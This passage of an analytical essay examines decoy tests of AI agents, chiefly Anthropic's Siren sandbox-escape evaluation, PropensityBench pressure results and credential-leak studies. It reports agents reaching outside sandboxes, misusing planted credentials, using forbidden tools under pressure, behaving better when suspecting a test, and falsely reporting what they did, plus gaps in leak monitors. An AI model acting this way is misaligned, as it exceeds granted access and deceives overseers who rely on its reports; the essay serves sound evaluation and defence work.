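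The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect of pressure. Under the benchmark's protocol, the figure without pressure comes from a single round of up to twelve turns. The figure with pressure covers that round and up to twelve more rounds, and one use of the forbidden tool at any point counts. If GPT-4o had a fixed 4.7% chance of using the tool in each round, regardless of what the messages said, its chance of using it at least once in thirteen rounds would be 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 46.5%. Its measured rate was 46.1%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, about half of its measured 77.8%, so repetition alone is a poor explanation for that model's rate.

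The calculation treats the rounds as independent, which is unrealistic for an agent that remembers the whole exchange. The messages themselves also seem to have had an effect, since over 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after one. But a neutral reminder might also have prompted an agent that had given up to try again, so twelve neutral reminders would make a good control.

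### When urgency matters

AutoHoney's finding that urgency has a limited effect seems to contradict these results. In PropensityBench, deadlines were as effective as the other kinds of pressure, so those other kinds don't explain the difference. Under time pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 15.9% of scenarios, compared with 7.2% when the messages offered it power.

A better explanation is that the two projects measured different acts. In PropensityBench, the agent can finish its assigned task by using the forbidden tool, so a deadline gives it a reason to do so. In AutoHoney, misbehaving means covertly serving some other goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, and a deadline for tidying up code gives the agent little reason to do that.

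The agents in PropensityBench also had no honest way to finish their tasks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes between pressure from threatening or aggressive wording and pressure that arises when an agent works out that it cannot complete the task within the rules. PropensityBench applies both at once. Ruan and colleagues, who meant their tasks to be solvable, found that pressure had a much smaller effect. Pressure often led models to reason about scheming without acting on it.

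Their result is less consistent with AutoHoney's on threats, which had a considerable effect in one project and little in the other. The threats may have differed in severity or in what they threatened.

All this suggests that urgency will most affect whether an agent uses a decoy credential when the credential would unblock the assigned task. A designer could check this by running the booking-website task in four versions, solvable and unsolvable, each with and without a deadline. Suppose the deadline raised use of Priya's token from 2% to 3% in the solvable version and from 10% to 30% in the unsolvable one. A test that mixed the two kinds of task equally would show an average rise of 10.5 points, which is too high for the solvable version and too low for the unsolvable one.

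### The entrapment objection

If the designer keeps adding temptation, almost any agent might eventually use the decoy token. A critic can then argue that the test measures the designer's ingenuity rather than the agent's character. This objection resembles an entrapment defense, in which a defendant argues that the police talked him into the crime.

Published tests give the critic some support. Ruan and colleagues first ran four models on each candidate scenario, with a conflicting goal and a light hint to pursue it, and kept the scenario only if at least one model schemed. This is a sensible way to find scenarios in which the settings make a difference, but it raises the overall rates of scheming by excluding scenarios in which every model behaved well. In PropensityBench, a model that gives up is just sent the next message, though in most offices giving up would end the task. GPT-4o gave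 up in about half of the rounds and still used the forbidden tool in 46% of scenarios.

One reply is that a well-designed test excludes any wording that could pass for permission. The texts that tempt the agent in Siren request a thorough search, stress the stakes or add urgency. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), AI judges discarded any text that was unrealistic or authorised the agent to leave the sandbox. Such a filter catches explicit permission more easily than implied permission. A conscientious agent might read an instruction to search everywhere as permission to open Priya's folder, though the instruction doesn't literally say so. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that wording about searching and authority may have led models to leave the sandbox. This is less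 of a problem for PropensityBench, whose agents had an explicit warning and could state the rule.

Even when a test rules out that the agent had permission to use the decoy, critics can still object that the temptation was extreme. To address this, the evaluator can vary the temptation from none to very strong and report the rate of misuse at each level, called a response curve. Sehwag and colleagues did this across their twelve messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's misuse rate was near its maximum by the fourth message, while GPT-4o's rose much more steadily. Since both models received the same messages, the test's design alone cannot explain the difference between them.

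A curve does not show which level of temptation resembles real work. Suppose one agent uses Priya's token in 1% of runs without pressure and 60% under the strongest pressure, while another stays close to 10% throughout. The first agent is safer for a company whose deployments are usually calm, but the second is safer for a company with frequent emergencies.

The curve also covers only the features that the designer chose to vary. The post *prism automating science of evals research* examines this problem in a test of whether a model will blackmail an executive. The designer also chose the test's fixed features, which include the severity of the compromising material, the manufactured urgency and the actions open to the model. Changing any of them might raise or lower the whole curve.

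The objection therefore holds against treating the misuse rate under strong temptation as a forecast of everyday misuse. It is much weaker against comparisons between models that faced the same temptation, and weakest when the designer has applied no pressure. Suppose an agent uses Priya's token even though its own token works, the task isn't urgent, and its instructions tell it to use only its own token. It is then hard to blame the designer for more than leaving Priya's token there.

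The comparison with the law is also limited, because courts care about entrapment for a reason that doesn't apply to an evaluator. It would be unfair to punish someone for a crime that the police induced, but an evaluator isn't deciding whether to punish the agent. Real deadlines, broken tools and impatient managers will tempt the agent whether or not the temptation is fair.

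## Anthropic's Siren test: credentials left outside a weakened sandbox

Siren, which Anthropic published on 24 November 2026, is the most complete public example of a decoy test for agents. Anthropic gives its Claude models routine work inside deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful, such as a credential, just outside. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) write in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that they built the test because sandboxes sometimes have flaws that are hard to anticipate, and because more capable models will find more ways out and be able to do more once outside.

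According to Clubic, Anthropic admitted in the summer of 2026 that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real companies during security tests, after a configuration error at its partner Irregular. The way out in those earlier tests was accidental, but for Siren the researchers left one on purpose. They chose flaws that are easy to find, so that the result would depend on whether Claude chose to leave and not on how good it was at breaking out.

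### The parts of a scenario

Each scenario combines a sandbox, a task, a decoy and text that tempts the agent. The researchers built 26 sandboxes from five common tools, which differ in how firmly they separate the agent from the computer it runs on. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, names several of these tools. Linux namespaces give a program a restricted view of a computer it shares with other programs. Docker containers package a program with its own files, and gVisor containers add a further barrier between the program and the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole separate computer.

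This variety makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one tool. For example, developers often use containers for convenience as well as security, so an agent might take a container's boundary less seriously than a virtual machine's.

The tasks are ordinary system maintenance, and the agent can't finish some of them without leaving the sandbox. The decoy would help with the task and is an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. Anthropic used Claude to write and test the tempting texts, and AI judges then filtered them. This produced more than 1,700 scenarios, about 65 for each sandbox.

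Suppose, to invent an example, that the agent has to diagnose and fix a company's nightly backup, which has stopped running. The log shows that the backup server rejected an expired password. The current password is in a file outside the sandbox. The user asks the agent to check everywhere, because the company can't go another night without a backup, but doesn't give it permission to leave the sandbox. The agent can report the expired password and ask for a new one, which leaves the backup broken for now, or it can leave the sandbox and get the password itself.

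Anthropic runs each weakened sandbox inside a second one that is cut off from the outside world, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), a long extract from a Wired report. An agent that leaves the first sandbox therefore does not reach a real company or the real internet, and everything it finds between the two barriers is part of the test.

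### Access, use and misuse

O'Rahilly and Kaviani record three kinds of behaviour. "Reaching outside" means accessing something beyond the sandbox, trying to access it, or just looking. In the backup example, an agent that lists the files outside counts as reaching outside even if it goes no further. "Use" means using the decoy, for instance by logging in to the backup server with the password. "Misaligned use" is Anthropic's term for what earlier sections called misuse.

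Separating use from misuse allows for honest misunderstandings. If a note in the agent's workspace said that current passwords were kept on the host machine (the computer that runs the sandbox), an agent might reasonably think it was supposed to fetch one. Logging in with that password would then count as use but not misuse.

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards of its commercial products to measure how the models themselves behave. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model reached outside the sandbox and the share in which it misused the decoy credentials. For the four recent models, it gives a combined range.

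| Model | Reached outside | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | above 32% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | above 32% | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% |

If each model attempted 1,700 scenarios once, Mythos 5 misused the decoy in about 440 of them, Mythos 5.1 in about 215, and each recent model in 10 to 27. The recent models still reached outside the sandbox fairly often, but they rarely went on to misuse the decoy. For each of them, misuse followed in less than 8% of the scenarios in which it reached outside, even if the highest misuse rate (1.6%) and the lowest rate of reaching outside (21%) belonged to the same model.

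Some press accounts mistook the misuse rate for the escape rate. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* reports that the 5.5 models left the sandbox 0.6 to 1.6% of the time, and *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the same figures for attempts to get out. 杨 points out that these figures cover only misuse. The recent models reached outside at least 13 times as often as those accounts imply. A company relying on the wrong figure would expect its agents to stay inside in over 98% of such scenarios, when the right figure is 68 to 79%.

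In a typical case of misuse, according to Clubic, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security. The agent's belief doesn't excuse the misuse under their definition, which depends on what a reasonable reader would conclude. For example, an instruction to check everywhere might convince an agent that it could log in with any password it found, but a sensible system administrator would not think it covered a password found beyond a security barrier.

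Such an agent is more like Opus 4.6 with the misplaced GitHub token than a schemer with a hidden goal. It tries to finish the job but interprets its permissions too broadly. Clearer instructions might therefore help, and Anthropic tested this both by removing the tempting words and by adding rules.

### Which words led the models outside

The researchers compared four versions of the tempting texts to find out which parts mattered. One kept the original wording, another removed deadlines and explicit costs, a third removed wording about searching and permissions, and the last removed the tempting text altogether. The last version still gives the agent the task, the flaw and the decoy, so it shows how often a model reaches outside the sandbox without encouragement.

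HeadTopics reports that the wording about searching and permissions may have led the models outside the sandbox. This fits the typical episode of misuse, in which the agent justifies its actions by reading its instructions too broadly.

Some of the 21 to 32% may therefore reflect how the models interpret broad instructions, rather than a willingness to cross a boundary they have recognised. The behaviour can still cause harm, since people often give colleagues and software broad instructions. Telling the models where the boundary is might be an easy remedy.

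The experiment is less informative about urgency. Siren mixes solvable and impossible tasks, so an average over all of them could hide an effect of deadlines on the impossible ones. Removing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. For example, a request to search everywhere might matter much more when the user has also said that the company is losing money. Detecting this would require versions with each feature alone and with both.

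### Telling the agent the rules

The simplest safeguard Anthropic tested was a passage in the system prompt that described the sandbox and set out six rules. According to Clubic and Infobae, the rules forbid the agent from reading the host machine's files outside its workspace, using credentials unrelated to its task, or sending data to unapproved destinations. If the task requires access the agent doesn't have, it must stop and tell someone.

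With this passage, the models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often. Accounts of this figure disagree. HeadTopics connects it with the experiment on tempting words. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by ETV Bharat, is ambiguous. It mentions that the models rarely misused what they found, then says "that rate" dropped to about 2% or less, so a reader could easily think that misuse had dropped.

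The 96% figure measures how much less often models reach outside the sandbox when the system prompt describes it and its rules. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that their safeguards reduce "how often models reach outside by up to 96%". The other numbers also support this reading. The recent models' misuse rate was already below 2% without the rules, so it can't be the rate that dropped to about 2%. Their rate of reaching outside started at 21 to 32%, so a drop to 2% would be a reduction of about 90 to 94%, which is within the reported range.

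Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios after reading the rules. Its original rate must have been very high. If the rules reduced the rate by at least 68% and left it at, say, 24%, the original rate was at least

*24% / (1 − 0.68) = 75%*

or a little lower if "nearly a quarter" means 23%. This also allows a rough comparison of what the models did once they had reached outside. Mythos 5 went on to misuse the decoy in somewhere between a quarter and just over a third of those scenarios, compared with less than 8% for the recent models. The newer models are therefore better in two respects: they reach outside less often, and they show more restraint when they do.

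The effect of the rules also changes how to interpret the original rates. If a recent model reaches outside in 25% of scenarios without the rules and 2% with them, uncertainty about its permissions probably explains most of the difference. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the rules. This is stronger evidence against it than its higher rate without them, because it was violating a clear instruction.

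A developer can copy this safeguard in a few minutes, but must know the agent's boundaries and write them down accurately. If the rules leave out a folder the agent needs, the agent will either stop unnecessarily or learn that the rules are unreliable.

### Giving the agent someone to tell

An agent that finds a flaw in the sandbox may have no obvious way to tell the people who could fix it. Anthropic therefore gave the models a tool for reporting flaws to the people in charge. This lowered the rate at which the models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points.

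These figures are in percentage points, so they are not directly comparable with the effect of the rules, which is a percentage of the original rate. If a model reaches outside in 30% of scenarios, a fall of 7 points takes it to 23%, while a fall of 68% takes it to about 10%. The largest fall, 33 points, must have been in an older model, because no recent model reached outside in more than 32% of scenarios.

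The researchers also added a second tool that let the agent check whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside the sandbox in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. The lowest rate is about the same as with the rules, but the highest is several times higher.

It is unclear why the reporting tool works. The agent may prefer to report a flaw when it has a convenient way to do so, as the researchers hope. They write that the agent worth building is one that finds such a flaw, stays inside the sandbox and warns someone. But the tool's presence also implies that flaws may exist and that somebody cares about them, so the agent may treat it as an unwritten rule against leaving, even if it never uses the tool. Anthropic could test this by giving some agents the same information in the system prompt without the tool. If they stayed inside as often as agents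 with the tool, the tool itself would be adding little.

In the backup example, a tool for reporting sandbox problems would not fix the backup either. The agent would still need a new password, and the people who maintain the sandbox may not manage the backup server. Unless the report reaches someone who can also help with the task, the agent will have as much reason to fetch the password as before.

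### Checking commands before they run

The other safeguard is a second model, called a classifier, so it does not rely on the agent's restraint. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks whether each action fits the user's request before it runs, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. In the backup example, the classifier should allow a command that reads the backup log and stop one that collects a password from outside the sandbox.

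Anthropic tested the classifier on recordings of the misuse episodes, and it blocked the first command directed at the decoy in 96 to 100% of them. But the researchers had tuned the classifier on those same episodes, and they warn that it might do worse on new ones. The usual solution is to set some cases aside for testing. For instance, Anthropic could tune the classifier on scenarios from 20 of the sandboxes and test it on scenarios from the remaining six.

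The test covered only commands typed into a shell (the text interface through which an agent runs programs), so the rate of 96 to 100% does not apply to actions Claude Code takes through other tools.

Replaying a recording also doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have asked the user for help, given up, or looked for another way to get the same password. And because every recording ended in misuse, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the replays couldn't show how often the classifier blocks legitimate commands.

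### All three together, and the cost

With the rules, the reporting tools and the classifier combined, misuse fell to 0% for five of the models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. For Mythos 5, that is one or two of 1,700 scenarios, compared with about 440 without the safeguards. A 0% result doesn't rule out a low rate of misuse, particularly because many scenarios share a sandbox.

Clubic reports that with this combination, two of the models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that could be done inside the sandbox. The agent may have stopped to ask unnecessarily, or the classifier may have blocked commands that the task required.

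Whether the safeguards are worth the unfinished work depends on the model. For Mythos 5, they prevented misuse in about 257 of every 1,000 scenarios, which is easily worth some unfinished work. For a recent model, they prevented misuse in at most 16 of every 1,000, and if that model was one of the two affected, they also left about 90 of every 1,000 solvable tasks unfinished.

Outside the test, the comparison looks worse for the safeguards, because most real tasks don't leave a useful credential behind a broken barrier. The safeguards have nothing to prevent in those tasks but could still hinder the work. But a single misused administrator password could cost a company much more than 90 interrupted jobs. A developer with a recent model might reasonably start with the written rules, which accounted for most of the effect on access, and add the classifier where the agent works near something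 valuable.

### Why the newer models did better

Misuse halved between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, then fell to about an eighth of that or less in Mythos 5.2, which suggests that behaviour changed quickly. Pogorelec (2026) reported on Mythos 5.2 two weeks before Anthropic published Siren, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The model had become better at finding software flaws and less inclined to break out of its sandbox, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more prone to misuse its abilities.

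Anthropic's main explanation is added training against breaking rules. O'Rahilly told Wired, in remarks that Slashdot reproduces, that the company had included it in its supervised learning data (examples of good behaviour that a model learns from) and in a few reinforcement learning environments (where a model learns by trial and reward). He said this "could be a driving factor for why it has improved so much".

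According to Infobae, the researchers say the added training does not fully account for Mythos 5.2's improvement. That model's use of the outside resources declined during reinforcement learning, but the timing does not identify the cause. Training one version of a model with the extra material and another without it would give a clearer answer, though it would be expensive for a model of this size.

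O'Rahilly also suggested that intelligence plays a part, because models reason about whether to give in to temptation and a smarter model may reason better. But the results don't follow intelligence closely. Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, fast models, had a misuse rate of no more than 1.6%, while Mythos 5, from a line of much larger models, had the highest rate. If reasoning helps, that is probably because training has taught the model what to consider.

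The newer models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. The four recent models raised that possibility in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 at 67%, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. So the models that suspected a test more often also misused the decoy less. The researchers say they can't tell whether suspicion made the models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care. O'Rahilly mentioned other experiments in which Claude behaved more responsibly when it believed a scenario was real, which would be evidence against the idea that suspicion makes models more careful.

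### Siren in release decisions

Since Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic has included Siren results in its system cards and used them in decisions about releasing models. The test suits this purpose because each new model can face the same scenarios as the last one, so a sudden rise in misuse would be a clear warning. A sustained fall is harder to interpret. Developers have a reason to train for a score that affects whether they can release a product, and a model may learn to recognise Siren's kind of scenario without becoming more careful elsewhere. Testing with new sandboxes and tempting texts that were not used in training would help to distinguish greater care from recognition of the test.

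O'Rahilly and Kaviani state that their rates are not estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The results also come from one company's tests of its own models, so they do not show how other developers' agents would behave in the same sandboxes.

The researchers also warn that their safeguards only make an agent less likely to leave, so operators still have to configure sandboxes properly and fix known flaws. Kaviani thinks this won't be enough either. According to ETV Bharat's summary of her remarks to Wired, she said models will keep finding zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that nobody has fixed yet, however quickly companies repair known ones.

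Siren doesn't directly test how an agent behaves after searching for an unknown flaw, because its flaws are deliberately easy to find. An agent that has spent an hour on such a search has already put considerable effort into getting out, and it may behave differently from one that comes across an obvious flaw while doing its job. Siren's misuse rates may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent would do after a long search.

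## How use of a decoy is recorded, attributed and scored

A misuse rate like those Anthropic reported from Siren is the result of several steps. An agent has to find the file that contains the decoy credential, open it, and then use what it has read without permission. The share of runs that end in misuse is therefore a product of three probabilities:

*P(misuse) = P(finds) × P(reads, given found) × P(misuses, given read)*

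Suppose an evaluator leaves an administrator password in an old notes file and runs each of two models 1,000 times. In these invented results, both models misuse the password in 4% of runs, but they differ at every step.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the file | 100 of 1,000 runs (10%) | 1,000 of 1,000 runs (100%) |
| Reads it, given found | 80 of 100 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
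| Misuses the password, given read | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Misuse in all runs | 4% | 4% |

Model A rarely finds the file, but when it reads the file, it misuses the password half the time. Model B always finds the file but often leaves it closed, and it usually ignores the password when it does read the file. If the evaluator moved the file into the folder where both models start work and changed nothing else, Model A's misuse rate would rise to 40% and Model B's would stay at 4%.

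That prediction could be wrong, because Model A may have found the file only in runs where it searched unusually hard, and an agent that searches hard might also be more willing to use a password. To check, the evaluator would have to move the file and run the test again. The 50% figure for Model A is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from 80 runs, not 1,000.

A low misuse rate may therefore mean only that the agent seldom found the decoy. An evaluator can rule this out by putting the password in a file that the task requires the agent to open. The first two probabilities are then 1, and every run tests what the agent does with the password. But the evaluator no longer learns whether the agent goes through files it doesn't need.

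### Four kinds of evidence

In the invented booking website example, an agent has a narrow deployment token and can also reach an administrator token that belongs to a colleague, Priya. The imitation server logs the time and token of every request. This log is the best evidence that someone used Priya's token. But her token would not appear in it if the agent never found the token, if the agent read it and left it alone, or if the agent pasted it into a public report.

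The evaluator can also compare the state of the server before and after the run. The deployment token could not have created a new administrator account, so finding one shows what the agent did with its extra access, even if the log has a gap. The comparison misses actions that leave the server unchanged, such as reading customer records.

A program can search everything the agent wrote for Priya's token in a fraction of a second. False matches are very unlikely because the token is a long random string. A match shows that the agent copied the token somewhere, but not why. The agent may have sent it to a stranger or quoted it in a warning to Priya. The search will find nothing if the agent uses the token without writing it out, by running a program that loads it from a file.

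Finally, a person or another language model can judge the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results. The transcript can show that the agent found or read the token as well as whether it used it, and a judge can compare what the agent did with what the task allowed. Judges are slower than the other methods and make mistakes, so it makes sense to use the log to establish whether the agent used the token and ask the judge only whether the agent had permission.

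### Secrets that a text search misses

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document to make an agent reveal credentials. One detector searched the text of the agent's reply for planted credentials. It raised no false alarms on ordinary requests, but it caught only 30% of attacks within a single exchange.

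Gradual leaks were harder to catch. The researchers wrote 50 artificial 20-turn conversations in which a secret leaked a little at a time. A search for the credential caught none, and a honeytoken detector caught three. Both checked each reply separately. A monitor that added up the estimated leakage over the whole conversation caught 45. Searching each message for one string therefore misses a secret that changes form or comes out in pieces.

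These rates may not carry over to other tests, since the set of conversations was small and the researchers call their results preliminary. They also left out credentials that an agent passes to its tools, and they describe this omission as a severe blind spot. Evaluators most need to check those credentials, because an agent that logs in with a decoy password normally puts it in a command rather than in its reply to the user.

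A decoy also sets off no alarm if the intruder takes a different credential. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for this. If an attacker picks at random among *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the detector misses a share β of the decoys that leak, then

*P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)*

With one real credential, four decoys and a detector that misses 10% of decoy uses, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The formula assumes that nothing nearby reveals which credential is real. If a settings file identifies the real one, the attacker can avoid the decoys, and the chance of detection may fall to almost zero.

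### Leaks in ordinary office work

An agent can expose a credential without trying to gain access to anything. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks with no attacker involved. In one task, the agent wrote welcome emails to new employees using their predecessors' files, which contained handover notes but also personal passwords, health information and an API key. In another, it copied the settings files for a company's automated software builds, which contained deployment tokens and other secrets, from a private repository to a public one.

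Each institute designed six of the 12 tasks, then ran all 12 ten times per model in its own version of the test environment. Another language model played the user and judged the transcripts. The researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Some covered correctness, such as whether the agent scheduled the meeting for the right day. The others covered safety, such as whether it kept internal notes out of an email to another company.

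The table combines the two sets of tasks and leaves out runs the institutes could not score. A run counts as fully correct or fully safe only if it met every criterion of that kind.

| Model and institute | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore | 54.3% | 49.1% | 19.0% |
| Model A, Korea | 55.8% | 48.7% | 17.5% |
| Model B, Singapore | 66.1% | 80.9% | 47.8% |
| Model B, Korea | 50.8% | 77.5% | 33.3% |
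| Model C, Singapore | 57.1% | 46.4% | 21.4% |
| Model C, Korea | 46.7% | 43.1% | 22.5% |

These rates are low partly because a single failed criterion fails the whole run. When the criteria are counted individually, the models met between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria in each set of tasks. Reviewers found that the agents were generally careful with obvious secrets such as passwords and API keys, but did worse when the user pushed them or the context was less clear. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the models met every correctness criterion but never met every safety criterion.

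The build settings task shows that a model can do a task well but unsafely, even when secrets are involved. In Korea's runs, the models met between 81% and 100% of the correctness criteria but were fully safe in at most 10% of runs. An evaluator who checked only whether the settings had arrived in the new repository would have recorded a success.

The two institutes' fully safe rates for each model were within about four percentage points of each other, but their fully correct rates for Model B differed by 15 points. Both institutes worked from the same task descriptions and tried to align their environments. When two teams test different models separately, a difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

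Accidental exposure differs from the misuse that most decoy tests look for. The agent that wrote the welcome emails was allowed to read the files, and its mistake would be to pass on something it found there. An agent that logs in with Priya's token has chosen to use access nobody gave it, although it may mean no harm. A service log will record the login, but it will contain no trace of the careless email until a recipient tries the key. A filter that removes credentials from outgoing messages would help prevent the exposure but not the login.

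### Runs that never reached the risk

Baek and colleagues faced the same problem as the evaluator whose agent never finds the notes file. An agent that fails to send an email can't have leaked anything in it, so counting the run as safe would reward incompetence. The researchers marked a criterion "not applicable" when the agent didn't get far enough to be tested on it, left it out of the safety rate, and reported how often this happened.

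Model C had the highest share of safety criteria that did not apply, at 67 of 350 (19.1%) in Korea's runs of the Korean tasks. It met 227 of the other 283 (80.2%). Counting the 67 as safe would have raised the rate to 84%. The difference would be much larger for an agent that crashed in most of its runs.

It isn't always obvious when a criterion applies. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove any sensitive data. It read only the titles, and the secrets were in the text underneath. The judge passed the agent on safety and called its failure to read the issues an "effective protective measure". A human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had nothing to remove. The reviewer was right, since the run doesn't show how the agent treats a secret it has seen.

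### Deciding whether the agent had permission

Baek and colleagues made the judge's work easier by asking factual questions where they could, such as whether any email disclosed an API key rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". People checked a tenth of the transcripts and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion, not what the agent had done.

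Judging whether the agent was authorised to send Priya's token to the server is harder than establishing whether it did, because the question of authorisation may not have a definite answer. If the user wrote "use whatever access you need", one reader might think this covers every token on the machine, while another might object that the user can't lend something that belongs to Priya. The judge has to consider who owns the credential, who has the authority to lend it and what a sensible employee would have understood, and careful people may still disagree.

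A designer can partly settle what counts as permission before the test begins. The scoring rules might state that only a message from Priya or the company's administrator counts. The designer could also show each version of the task to several people and drop any version where they disagree about what the agent may do. If the results then report use and misuse separately, as Anthropic did in Siren, readers can see how many cases depend on the judge's view of permission.

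Even careful rules can fail when a model plays the user. Baek and colleagues found that the simulated user sometimes invented approvals, facts and booking details that were not in the scenario. If it tells the agent that Priya doesn't mind, and the agent then uses her token, that use is much more excusable than the designer intended. Giving the simulated user more background and telling it to stick to it mostly solved the problem, but a judge should still read the user's messages as well as the agent's.

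High agreement between a judge and human reviewers can also be misleading when misuse is rare. If agents misuse a decoy in 2% of runs, a judge that labels every run "no misuse" will agree with the reviewers 98% of the time and miss every case of misuse. Evaluators should therefore report the share of misuse cases found by reviewers that the judge also detected. A random sample of 100 runs out of 1,000 would contain only about two such cases, so reviewers also need to check runs that the log or a text search has flagged.

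The agent's own account cannot replace any of this. In one of the refund tasks, an agent reasoned correctly that it must not tell the customer about internal risk warnings on her account, but then included them in its message to her and recorded that it had not revealed them. In a flight-booking task, an agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared, then added the flights to a calendar. A judge who trusted these statements would have scored both runs wrongly. A judge could be misled in the same way by a closing summary in which an agent claims to have left a decoy credential alone.

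### When someone else uses the decoy

An alert shows that somebody used a credential, but not who, and a planted secret can reach people outside the test. Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data from at least three providers was exposed. In the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred decoy AWS keys, tried some of them within hours, and later made tens of thousands of requests with them.

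According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the team could trace these thefts because it had put each secret in only one request to one provider. When someone used a key, the team knew which prompt it had come from, but not who had stolen it, since a prompt may pass through a broker, a reseller and a hosting company on its way to the model. Moore therefore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to use of the secrets. Some secrets leaked even though the provider had rejected the request before the model ran. Moore concluded that someone was copying the data as requests entered the provider's systems.

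Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* states that any use of a secret proved that someone had read the prompt. This is a little too strong for the web addresses, because an automated program can open a link no person has seen. A visit still proves that the text reached a system that wasn't supposed to have it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a case in which someone in China opened a link 24 days after the team had sent it. The article also cautions that the study does not show that all AI providers leak.

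A triggered decoy does not prove that the tested agent used it. The model behind an agent often runs on another company's computers. When the agent opens a file, the contents become part of the next prompt, so a copy of the decoy leaves the evaluator's machine even if the agent then ignores it. A sandbox does not prevent this, because the agent needs its connection to the model. If the decoy is a live AWS key and someone at the model provider steals and uses it, the evaluator will get an alert about a key that the agent read but did not use.

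Attributing outsiders' use of a decoy to the agent would be worst for the best-behaved agents. Suppose outsiders use the decoy in 0.5% of runs. If the agent uses it in another 1%, a third of the alerts are wrongly attributed to the agent. If the agent uses it in only 0.1%, five in six alerts are wrongly attributed.

Timing can help identify a decoy's user, but not by itself. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of decoy servers offering settings files with fake AWS keys inside. Over six days, visitors took 53 keys and tried each one within ten seconds, about as fast as an agent might. hrbrmstr could attribute the thefts by comparing the server logs, which recorded the internet address that took each key, with the keys' alerts, which showed when someone used them.

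An evaluator should give each run its own decoy, so that an alert can be traced to one transcript. The evaluator then counts a use only if the transcript contains a command that would have sent the credential and the service log contains a request from the sandbox's address at the same time. An alert with no matching command suggests a leak, or perhaps a security program that tests any key it finds. If the decoy is for an imitation service that only the sandbox can reach, an outsider who steals it cannot use it.

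### What a result of zero means

Even with perfect records, an agent that never misused the decoy in a test may still do so occasionally. If the agent misuses it with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misuse in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In Siren, five of the six models had a misuse rate of 0% with all the safeguards in place. For 1,700 independent runs, the bound is about 0.18%, or one run in 570. A model that misused credentials at that rate would still have a one-in-twenty chance of showing no misuse in all 1,700 runs.

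The sixth model, Mythos 5, had a rate of 0.1%, which means one or two cases. The same method gives upper bounds of about 0.28% for one case and 0.37% for two. The test therefore barely distinguishes Mythos 5 from the models with a perfect score.

Siren's runs are not fully independent, however, because about 65 scenarios share each of the 26 sandboxes. If a model's behaviour depended entirely on the sandbox, so that it misused the decoy in all of a sandbox's scenarios or in none, the test would amount to 26 independent trials and the upper bound would be about 11%.

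The truth probably lies somewhere between 0.18% and 11%. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of independent runs with this formula, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group:

*effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

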